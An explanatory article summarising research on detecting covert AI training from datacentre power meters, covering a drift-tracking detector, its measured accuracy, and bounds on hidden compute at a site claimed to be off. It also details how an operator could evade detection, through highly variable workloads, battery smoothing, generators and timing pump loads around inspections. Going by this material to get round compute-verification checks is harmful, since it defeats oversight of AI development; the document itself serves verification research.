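Inspectors can't be in every data hall all year, so researchers have looked for instruments that work without the operator's cooperation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on a site's incoming power supply could reveal a hidden training run.

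The method relies on GPUs pausing together during training, which makes the site's power draw rise and fall about once a second. A site that answers users' requests has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at random and the work keeps changing.

The beat drifts when a machine slows down or the hall warms up, so a test for one fixed frequency loses it. The detector follows the drift instead:

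1. It takes five minutes of readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with that frame's typical level. This is the contrast.
3. It looks for the path through the frames that has the highest total contrast, subtracting a penalty whenever the path jumps to a different frequency.
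4. It raises an alarm if the path's score is above a threshold.

The score is

*V = (total contrast along the best path − total size of its jumps) / number of frames*

Engineers developed this kind of tracking for sonar, and astronomers use it to search for gravitational waves. Random noise can produce high contrast in one frame, but it rarely does so at nearly the same frequency in the next 35.

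Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of simulated five-minute recordings without a dominant training run would cause a false alarm. The detector then detected every unhidden run whose beat drifted little or moderately, and 96% of those with the most drift. A simpler test that assumed a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Utilities often bill and schedule from 5- to 15-minute totals, which would erase the beat.

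An operator who knew about the detector could try to hide the beat. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of doing so, each at several strengths, and the detector caught at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings. The only strategy that hid most recordings was to vary the amount of work between exchanges very widely. At its strongest, it hid 73% of the five-minute recordings without slowing the computers, but the model learned less efficiently. In a small experiment on a single GPU, the model needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

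A meter can record for much longer than five minutes. Testing every five minutes with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every site, so Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's results into one test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. It detected 87% of the runs that used the strongest hiding strategy, half of them within the first hour. Waiting longer would not help much, because nearly all of the remaining 13% had a beat too faint for the test to detect. A government determined to train a model in secret might also be willing to use 93% more computing.

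The main weakness of these results is that all the power readings were simulated. The simulation of training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of ordinary use themselves and have not checked it against a real site. If real services have a stronger rhythm than the simulated ones, false alarms will be more common. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test the detector on real clusters, and until they do, the percentages are best treated as a reason to run that test.

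The detector also responds to any regular, repeating pattern. In a further simulation, more elaborate detectors flagged five kinds of non-training load, including a regular stream of user requests, as training at least 97% of the time. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect a site, but it doesn't prove a violation.

A battery that discharges while the GPUs calculate and recharges while they pause would keep the power draw at the meter steady, hiding the fluctuations that reveal training. Operators already install such storage for reasons other than concealment, as at Microsoft's Atlanta site and in NVIDIA's GB300 racks. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the storage and the computers, but with a GB300 that would require a meter inside every rack.

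### A site that is "off" but still draws 3 MW

Total power is a cruder measure than rhythm, but for a shutdown it is the more natural one, since a cluster that is off should draw very little. In a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers work out how much computing an operator could hide from a power meter. If *C* is the amount of declared work, the energy limit on hidden work is

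*hidden work ≤ (uncertainty in energy per declared operation × C + uncertainty in overhead) / energy per hidden operation*

Overhead means everything other than computing, such as cooling. At a busy site, the limit on hidden work is very loose. In the worst case, based on measurements from NVIDIA A100 GPUs, hidden work could equal 116% of what the machines could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. With the tightest restrictions on the operator, it fell to 5.9%.

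If a site claims to be off, *C* is zero and the first term disappears. All the remaining doubt is about the overhead.

Suppose a site declared off still draws 3 MW, about as much as one of the 60 main switchboards at Meta's cluster. Kimpson and colleagues use an illustrative 1,100 watts per accelerator, made up of 850 for peak computing and 250 for overhead. If the whole 3 MW went to accelerators, the number running would be

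*3,000,000 / 1,100 ≈ 2,700*

That is about 340 servers of eight GPUs, a small share of an 83,000-GPU cluster, but each server might be able to run its own copy of a large model. An operator could run more servers than this by slowing the chips so that each drew less power.

The operator will say that other equipment accounts for the 3 MW, and much of it probably does. The table gives an invented breakdown.

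| Equipment | Claimed draw |
|---|---|
| Coolant pumps and fans | 1.2 MW |
| Storage, network switches and management controllers | 0.7 MW |
| Losses in transformers and UPS equipment | 0.4 MW |
| Lighting, offices and security | 0.3 MW |
| Battery charging | 0.2 MW |
| Unexplained | 0.2 MW |

The unexplained 0.2 MW could power about 180 accelerators. But if each item used 20% less than the operator claimed, the unexplained power would be 0.76 MW, enough for about 690. Inspectors can't remove this doubt by measuring the pumps once and subtracting the result, because the operator could run the pumps at full speed during the measurement and slow them down afterwards, freeing power for computing without changing the total power draw.

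Generators and batteries cause the opposite problem, because they can supply machines without any of that power passing through the grid meter. The true load is

*load = grid supply + generator output + battery discharge − battery charging*

A 6-megawatt-hour battery could run 2,700 accelerators for about two hours, so inspectors who stayed for a day would be there when it ran out or recharged. Generators can run as long as someone delivers fuel. Inspectors would need a meter on each generator and battery, or seals that show whether anyone has started or connected them.

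Some simple tests would narrow the doubt considerably:

- **Switch things off one at a time.** If the operator stops the pumps and the reading falls by 0.5 MW instead of 1.2, the breakdown was wrong.
- **Leave the pumps off.** Liquid-cooled processors that were secretly running would soon overheat and shut down. A cluster that has been off for a day doesn't need the cooling, though a hidden room with its own cooling system would pass this test.
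- **Wait for the batteries to fill.** Their charging should then fall almost to zero.
- **Check the meter.** Staff connect a load of known size before and after the reading, as an electrician tests a meter on a live source.

Meters closer to the racks would help more than any of these, because their readings would exclude pumps and lights. A panel at Meta's site carries up to 197.5 kW, enough for about 180 accelerators at 1,100 watts each. Inspectors could open and seal the breaker on every feed to such a panel, including feeds from any UPS, and then test the panel for voltage. This would confirm that the racks it supplies are off without relying on the operator's figures for pumps and lighting.
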